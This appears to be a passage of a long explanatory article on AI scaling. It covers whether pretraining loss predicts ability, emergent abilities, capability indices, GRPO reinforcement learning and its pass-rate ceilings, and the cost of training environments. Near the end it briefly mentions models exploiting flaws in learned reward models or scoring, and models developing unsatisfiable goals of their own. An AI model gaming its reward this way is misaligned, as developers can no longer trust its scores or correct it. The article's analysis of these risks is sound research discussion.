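Ord also points out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. He tested the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his results changed little depending on which he used.

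That is reassuring about code in general, but less so about OpenAI's code. OpenAI's chart uses a single company's codebase, whereas each of Ivanov's mixes combined three datasets, and the losses on single datasets did not always agree so well. A second curve on recent web text would resolve much of this doubt, and OpenAI could easily produce one.

### Equal losses, equal abilities

The best evidence that loss tracks ability comes from models that differ only in size and amount of training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. At many points during training, they tested the models on 12 sets of questions, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Models with the same loss had about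 the same scores, whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less.

So within a single training recipe, a base model's loss seems to predict most of its performance. The average score over dozens of tasks follows the loss more closely than the score on any single task does, because the irregularities of individual tasks partly cancel out.

In the same experiments, though, some scores stayed at the level of random guessing for a long stretch of training and then rose quickly. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if smaller or less trained models lack it and nobody could have predicted from their results that stronger models would have it. Researchers have disputed whether such jumps are real since 2023.

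### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

Suppose a problem has a single correct answer that is $n$ tokens long, and the model's mean loss on those tokens is $L$. The probability that it writes the whole answer correctly is the product of the token probabilities, or

$$P(\text{exact match}) = e^{-nL}.$$

If every correct token has the same probability, the results look like this:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
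|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The probability in the first column and the number of correct tokens both rise smoothly. But on a 20-token answer, the model appears to have no ability until it gets about 80% of tokens right, and then its success rate rises from 1.2% to 82%. Small tests exaggerate this jump, because a model with a true success rate of 1.2% will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time.

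Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps in ability come from metrics that give no credit for partly correct answers. They tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy rose suddenly with model size when the entire answer had to be right, but improvement was smooth when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models did slightly better than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect.

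"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing metrics, an exact match or a multiple-choice mark. The paper also produced "emergence" on purpose in image models by scoring them harshly enough.

This is a strong argument against the idea that something inside the model must change abruptly. It is less reassuring in practice, because people often need the entire answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Someone who wants to know when a model will be able to write working programs cares about the exact-match column, which rises steeply.

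The formula does suggest how to forecast that rise. Taking logarithms gives $-\ln P = nL$, so the logarithm of the success rate changes smoothly even when the success rate does not. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores used this logarithm. But $L$ is the loss on answers to the kind of problem being tested, while the published curves give the average loss over all the tokens of a codebase, most of which may have little to do with such problems.

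### Tipping points with continuous metrics

Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation by replacing accuracy with continuous metrics on a four-option multiple-choice exam. They first used the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and then the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. If all-or-nothing marking had caused the jump in performance, the jump should have disappeared under these metrics.

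On the exams, all three metrics stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Accuracy on school mathematics started to rise at about the same loss. The 2.2 figure applies only to Du and colleagues' tokenizer and data, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures. Based on these results, they proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is below some level.

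This refutes the simplest version of the mirage argument, but a continuous metric can also fail to show progress. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.05, then learns that an exam question is normally followed by one of those letters and gives each of them 0.24. Its loss on the correct letter falls from 3.00 to 1.43. But the correct letter still has 25% of the four options' combined probability, so a metric that only compares the options with one another doesn't change. That score starts to rise only when the model can distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. That may well be the ability people care about, but the model could have been learning what it needs for some time before the score rises.

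### When the random seed decides

A third explanation starts from the fact that developers rarely train the same large model twice. A number called the *seed* determines a run's random starting parameters and the order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers many times at each size with different seeds. In one task, models learned to count from one number to another in short sequences and then had to do so in longer ones.

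At some model sizes, the scores formed two separate clusters, with some runs succeeding and others largely failing. As models got larger, a greater share of runs landed in the successful cluster, rather than every run doing slightly better. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in multiple-choice questions and grammar, and the two clusters remained when they used continuous measures of loss.

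Suppose, for illustration, that every run scores either 10% or 90%, and that the share of runs scoring 90% is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. The average scores are then 18%, 42% and 66%, a steady improvement. A developer who trains only one model of each size will most likely see 10%, 10% and 90%, and conclude that the ability emerges at the largest size. With different seeds, the jump might have appeared at a smaller or larger size.

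The clusters seem to appear fairly abruptly once a model is big enough, while it is still too small for most runs to succeed. So there may be a real threshold, at a smaller size than the one where people notice the ability. Nobody can afford to check this at the frontier, because it would mean repeating a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier models also learn from far more varied data than the data in a counting task, so their results may depend less on luck.

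These explanations are compatible. An exact-match score can exaggerate a jump that would still be visible with a better metric, and chance can shift the model size at which the jump appears. Under all of them, a smooth curve of average loss like the one in OpenAI's chart is consistent with abilities that arrive suddenly, at points on the curve that are hard to predict.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

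Comparing loss with ability across many years requires a measure that can distinguish between weak models as well as between strong ones. Single benchmarks can't do this, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to combine results from many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

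The method gives every model an ability $\theta$ and every benchmark a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as their benchmarks overlap enough to link them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same formula to individual mathematics questions. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI.

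For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a made-up slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 127 would be expected to score 21%, and one with an ability of 149 would be expected to score 71%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, they would score 85% and 98%, so the gap would shrink from 50 points to 13. The index can keep rising past the ceiling of any one benchmark as long as someone keeps writing harder tests.

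The index's units depend on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large a practical improvement as one from 140 to 150. The index also measures only what the benchmarks test. Developers train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, so the score may rise faster than general ability.

### GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared the two measures for models from both companies. oaoage gives the figures, and describes the scores as AECI, Anthropic's version of the index:

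| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points, which is more than the difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell 14 times as much, but the score rose by only 10 points. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it was clearly weaker than o1 and o3. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

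Lorica attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length before answering. Developers measure the loss on the base model, before this training, so it can't reflect that gain. Measuring the finished model's loss while it reasons wouldn't reveal the gain either. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, doesn't reduce perplexity.

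GPT-4.5 was still better than GPT-4o, a comparable model that also lacked extended reasoning, so it doesn't show that a lower loss is useless. OpenAI had improved the base model for GPT-4.5 and the later training for its reasoning models, and over this period the later training raised the score more.

The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that the ECI started to rise faster in 2024. Its best fit to the data used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend.

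Techkoll summarises a possible explanation, which three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, present as a hypothesis. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of tokens, for example by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Progress in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and neither index limits how much models can write.

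Of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI studied, only WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so they have less opportunity to benefit from long trial and error. That could explain the result, but the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

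An industry-wide index can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training caused both speed-ups and that Anthropic began it later.

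### Why an average can miss what matters

The loss also gives every token the same weight, regardless of how much it affects whether the answer is correct. Suppose a 1,000-token proof has one difficult step, and a single token determines whether that step is right. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.50, the model goes from almost never getting the step right to getting it right half the time, but the mean loss on the proof falls by only 0.004.

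Now suppose another model learns the author's style but nothing about the proof, and this raises the probability of each of 100 routine tokens from 0.50 to 0.55. The mean loss falls by 0.0095, more than twice as much.

A higher loss also doesn't always mean a less capable model. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. Smaller differences of this kind, such as unfamiliar formatting, are common and can change the loss without affecting anything a user would notice.

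In practice, the loss tracks capability better than these examples suggest, because a large dataset contains many kinds of difficulty and a better model usually improves on most of them. The loss is a less reliable guide when a developer changes the mix of training data. For example, adding more code may lower the loss on code while the model gets no better, or even slightly worse, at history.

### When more pretraining makes a worse model

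A model with a lower loss can even turn out worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving as it was trained on more text. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

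Springer and colleagues concluded that *overtraining* (using far more text than training computation alone would justify) does damage by making a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, the loss rose more in the models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it too does more damage to the abilities those models gained in pretraining. If additional pretraining lowers the loss by 0.02 but increases the damage from fine-tuning by 0.03, the final model is worse. Gentler fine-tuning can postpone the problem, but sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

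OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, more than three times as many as Microsoft AI's model per active parameter. Frontier developers overtrain too, so the effect could matter to them. But the clearest example is a very small model after ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models may tolerate more text, and developers who test each stage of training would probably notice such a decline and adjust their training.

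### What can the loss forecast?

The loss works well for comparing base models made with the same recipe and for planning a larger run, but it doesn't reliably indicate which company has the better product or when a model will first be able to do a specific task.

Across the 19 open models Ivanov studied, a formula based on loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Later models generally scored higher at the same loss, presumably because of better post-training, so including the date improves the prediction. However, the models span only 18 months, and all of them are reasoning models, so the data don't include the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models that separates o3 from GPT-4o.

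Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.70 to 0.68 combines a forecast of loss with a forecast of ability. Loss is fairly easy to forecast. At METR's rate for 2026, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, or in about three years at the earlier rate. Ability is much harder to forecast, because OpenAI's post-training improved along with its base models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the breakthrough in mathematics came from reaching a loss of 0.76. OpenAI could find out by giving GPT-4's base model the same post-training as GPT-6.2 and measuring how much of the new mathematics it could do.

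## What happens when the metric has a ceiling, as in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning produces much of the ability that the pretraining loss doesn't measure. Its usual metric is the pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. On any fixed set of problems, the training signal fades as the model approaches that limit, and progress often levels off far below it. Developers change the problems to keep training going.

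### Scoring attempts against each other

The standard method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which also served as a baseline in the experiments with evolution strategies. Each round goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks a batch of problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics.
2. The current model writes a group of attempts at each problem.
3. The checker gives every attempt a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
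4. The algorithm turns each reward into a score that compares the attempt with the rest of its group.
5. An update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the score. (This applies the policy-gradient identity, with a limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability.)

The updated model then writes fresh attempts. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its score is

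$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the attempts in the same group. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce exactly the same scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. In a group of 16 attempts, a single success scores +3.87 and a single failure scores −3.87.

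As in the earlier example with eight answers, every score is zero if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, and the model learns nothing. With a pass rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$:

| Pass rate on the problem | Groups of 16 with no signal | Groups needed for one with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 1.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 98% | 63 |

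The next-token loss also gives weaker corrections as a model improves, but it gives some correction at every token. In reinforcement learning near the metric's ceiling, most attempts produce no correction, and generating them takes a lot of compute. In one typical set-up with 80 chips, 64 only generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes that set-up and tests two remedies. The first leaves groups with no signal out of the batch. The second permanently drops a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%, because a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. Both raised the level that training eventually reached, but the second uses up the training set as the model improves.

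### A pass rate that levels off

Khatri and colleagues wanted an equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws, and their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. After a steep early rise, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

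$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the main test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run gave a ceiling of 0.645, with $B = 1.70$ and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The team then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate closely followed the predicted curve.

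With these values, the model makes 93% of its eventual gain in the first 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% in the first 100,000. Late in training, each doubling of computation removes about two thirds of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Under the Chinchilla law, by contrast, halving the distance to the floor takes about a hundred times as much computation. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore gets close to its limit much sooner than pretraining does.

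An ordinary power law would not have shown this. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. It predicted 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 for both ranges.

### What moves the ceiling?

A ceiling of 0.645 is well short of 100%, so something other than the metric's maximum was holding the model back. Several changes to the model or the training method raised it:

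| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The first row shows a surprisingly large gain from a technical detail. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities, so a small rounding error can distort an update.

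Repeated runs differed by up to about 0.02, so the gains in the table are probably real, but they can't simply be added together. When Khatri and colleagues undid the changes in their final recipe one at a time, including the precision fix, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed. Other parts of the recipe had apparently made the fix unnecessary for that model, although it still helped Llama 4 Scout.

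Many popular refinements mostly changed how fast a run approached the ceiling, not the ceiling itself. Short tests can therefore make the worse method look better. Smaller batches did better early on, but larger ones overtook them. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the final result.

### Saturating curve or straight line?

Meta reported in 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. Under this *log-linear* relationship, every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. A pass rate can't keep rising this way forever, but the pattern might hold over the range of computation that a developer can afford.

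Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both laws on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point the total computation was nearly twice that of the first 200.

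Over the first 200 updates, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. During the extra training, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off on several benchmarks and in its average score. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' forecast was easier in this respect because their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

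For the model trained on both subjects, the log-linear and saturating laws each explain about 98% of the variation in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition scores they were fitted to, but their long-run predictions are very different. The log-linear fit adds about 6.6 points each time GPU-hours double and would reach 100% at roughly 1.3 million GPU-hours, while the saturating fit levels off at 46.6%.

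Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, both laws are good approximations over a limited range. A short stretch of an S-shaped curve looks straight on a logarithmic scale, so either law may be good enough for planning the next doubling. The final level is much harder to estimate, as is the floor of the pretraining loss. On one coding benchmark, the saturating fit for the mathematics-only model had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, which means that the data showed no ceiling.

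The returns may also be poor well before the ceiling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare two ways of improving its reasoning models. Letting a model write 100 times as much when answering typically brought the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such large increases were feasible at first because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, 3.75% of its pretraining computation according to Khatri and colleagues. Another 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times the pretraining computation.

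Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data behind this estimate are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both objections seem right. A ratio taken from a few of one company's charts also reflects any flaws in that company's training recipe at the time, and the experiments with batch size and precision show how much a recipe can matter.

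### New abilities or better odds?

Does the ceiling exist because reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable at what it could already do? One way to check is to give the base model many more attempts. *Pass@N*, or coverage, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $N$ is

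$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 0.5%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass rate on a single attempt has risen from about 10% to 45%, but its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern in real models. Given enough attempts, base models caught up with their trained versions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites many researchers who concluded that the training mainly helps a model produce solutions it could already find, and makes its solutions somewhat less varied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the reason. If every attempt at a problem fails, the algorithm has no successful reasoning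 to reinforce, and this happens on the problems just beyond the model's reach.

The results of Cheng and colleagues are more mixed. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after training on mathematics:

| Benchmark | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
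| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
| CodeContests | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% | 46% | 100% | 97% |
| BoxNet | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

The single-attempt score rose on every benchmark, while coverage fell on three and rose on three. Several of the changes in coverage are small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and the number solved fell from 27 to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. For Google's Gemma 3 model, trained on the same problems, the number solved on AIME 2025 instead fell from 20 to 18.

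Lucky guesses also distort coverage. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing would solve 99% of them within 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A base model that gives more varied wrong answers is also more likely to reach the right one by chance. The coverage figures would be more convincing if they included only attempts with sound reasoning.

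BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, is the clearest case of wider coverage. The base model rarely succeeded at it, so there was more room to improve. Coverage rose to 51% after training on mathematics, and to 67% when the training also included coding problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create abilities by making a model more reliable at the steps it can already do. Small gains per step multiply, as small gains per token do in exact-match scores. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a task needing 100 correct steps in 0.003% of attempts, and would probably fail 1,024 times in a row. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time.

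Cheng and colleagues sorted the base and trained models' solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is faster.

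Sixteen answers are too few to prove that the base model lacked a strategy, since a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in any of them. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, training keeps the strategies that work on the training problems, in the base model's proportions, and suppresses the rest. If the base model uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and only the last two work in training, the trained model uses those two 60% and 40% of the time. Test problems that need the first strategy then become harder or impossible, while those that need the other two become easier. This proves that coverage can widen without new strategies. It can't show that training never creates them, because the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies.

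The evidence for reweighting is strongest for short problems and brief training. But the difference between gaining a new ability and improving the odds of a correct answer matters less to users than it may seem. A correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless someone can identify it, and reliable checkers usually exist only for the kinds of problems that developers train on.

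### How much can one attempt teach?

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses information theory to give another explanation for the limits of reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token can give a model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long the attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If it takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

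A pass-or-fail attempt gives at most one bit of information, and only when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 99%, the average attempt gives only 0.08 bits, because the result is almost always a pass.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. At no more than one bit per attempt, all its reinforcement learning supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. A small number of parameters should be enough to store that much information. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest version, with about 3 million trainable parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion.

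*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

Part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the same model started at 88% in another of the paper's set-ups. The researchers also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Still, training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%, about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

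The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can do so much with so few bits because those bits are about the task itself. Most of the information in a page of text concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas a pass or fail shows only whether the model did the task. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about repeated attempts. Features that help will keep appearing alongside high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out. A model that imitates a written solution has no such way to tell helpful features from irrelevant ones.

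Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for pretraining also overstates how much a model can usefully learn. Once a model's loss is close to its floor, most of those 3 bits come from the unpredictability of the text, which can't teach the model anything general. If only 7% of the loss were still removable, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated for Kimi K2 on educational web text, the useful part would be about 0.2 bits per token. That would still be 2,000 times as much per token as from a 10,000-token attempt.

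Ord accepts that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills deeply, so he expects fewer of the unplanned abilities that larger pretraining runs used to bring.

According to the blog post, the shortage of bits is real, and reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong. A few million bits can be enough to select among the skills a base model already has, but not to teach it English. Developers therefore use mid-training to raise the pass rate on the target tasks before reinforcement learning begins.

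### Restoring headroom

The simplest way to restore the signal is to replace solved problems with harder ones. The new problems can't be too hard, because a pass rate of 1% wastes as many groups as a pass rate of 99%. A *curriculum* avoids this by starting with easier versions of the problems and making them harder as the model improves.

Software can generate some of these problems without limit. For example, a short program can produce new examples of Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments with evolution strategies, and make them harder by including more numbers. An adaptive *environment* (a simulated setting in which a model acts and receives rewards) can adjust its difficulty to keep the pass rate near 50%. The risk is that the model becomes excellent at Countdown without becoming good at much else.

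In self-play, the model itself provides harder challenges as it improves. A program that plays Go against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so the results stay informative. Although the win rate has a ceiling, strength of play has no known limit. But Ord points out that DeepMind's Go program became superhuman at Go and still couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Developers can use self-play outside games by having one model set problems and another solve them, but they need a reliable way to check the answers.

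E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* advertises environments built from financial market data as "non-saturating". The start-up argues that successful trading makes markets more efficient, so old strategies stop working. That is true of live markets, but recorded prices don't react to a model's trades. A model could learn everything predictable in a fixed set of recordings, as it could with any other dataset.

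Developers can also keep the task and change the reward. A *rubric* gives marks for separate criteria, so two reports that would both pass might score 12 and 17 out of 20. Cheng and colleagues used coding problems where the reward was the share of ten tests the program passed. Partial credit helps with hard tasks too, because attempts that all fail can still differ in how far they got. But a rubric has a maximum score, and Ord doubts that a model can get more than a few useful bits from finer marks.

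Rewards for speed are the most similar to the pretraining loss, because they are continuous and the best possible value is usually unknown. Suppose four programs all give the right answer, in 10, 8, 8 and 6 seconds. With pass-or-fail rewards, every score is zero. If the reward is minus the running time, the scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the model can keep learning to write faster code.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, the scores would be unchanged if the times were 8.01, 8.00, 8.00 and 7.99 seconds, even though these differences might be only measurement noise. A developer can this way make the metric appear to have room for improvement again long after the useful improvements have run out. Finer rewards also give a model more opportunities to exploit flaws in the scoring.

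### What does a new task cost?

Pretraining data was mostly text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had built millions of realistic office tasks that could be marked automatically, so developers now pay companies to build these environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would be about a tenth of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

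The suppliers are still fairly small. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Microsoft AI's chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among the backers of Plato, which builds simulated workplaces where agents practise whole jobs.

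The cost of computation gives developers a reason to pay for good tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a 2025 article by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, says that attempts at frontier tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens. At the article's guide price of $15 per million tokens, one attempt costs $1.50. If a developer makes 16 attempts in each of 20 rounds, a single task uses $480 of computation, all of it wasted if the task is badly designed. Mechanize expected the cost per task to rise about fivefold within a year, to a few thousand dollars, as attempts got longer. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is sound if developers reuse tasks that much.

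The model eventually learns all it can from each task in this system, but developers can keep adding new ones. Mathematics alone could supply them for a long time, because a proof checker can verify a proof of any formal statement, including one nobody has proved yet. Work that is hard to grade, such as managing people, will probably run short of good tasks much sooner.

No pass rate can exceed 100%, but reinforcement learning can keep improving models, only because people (increasingly with help from models) keep adding tasks. If a developer stopped adding tasks, its models' gains would level off fairly soon. The pass rate is a poor measure of long-term progress, since a model that solves 60% of this year's tasks may be far better than one that solved 60% of last year's.

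## What can go wrong when a metric is pushed without limit?

Training a model on a metric that can always be improved raises two separate worries. The model may eventually get worse by developers' standards even as its score improves. It may also develop goals of its own that can never be satisfied. Researchers have measured the first problem in some detail, while the evidence about the second is newer and more mixed.

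### Goodhart's law

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The idea comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose people usually prefer longer answers from an AI model because they tend to contain more information. If a developer trains the model on those people's ratings, its answers may keep growing long after the extra length has stopped helping.

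The next-token loss on fresh text is unusually hard to cheat, because the correct token is set by text that somebody has already written, and memorising the training text doesn't help. The loss is an imperfect guide to ability, as GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. But lowering it further has mostly helped less than people hoped rather than caused harm, although overtraining can damage later fine-tuning.

A learned reward is much easier to exploit. A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and it makes mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes the answers, so training moves it towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers may be unlike any that people rated, and the reward model's predictions are least reliable for such answers.

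### How far can a developer push a reward model?

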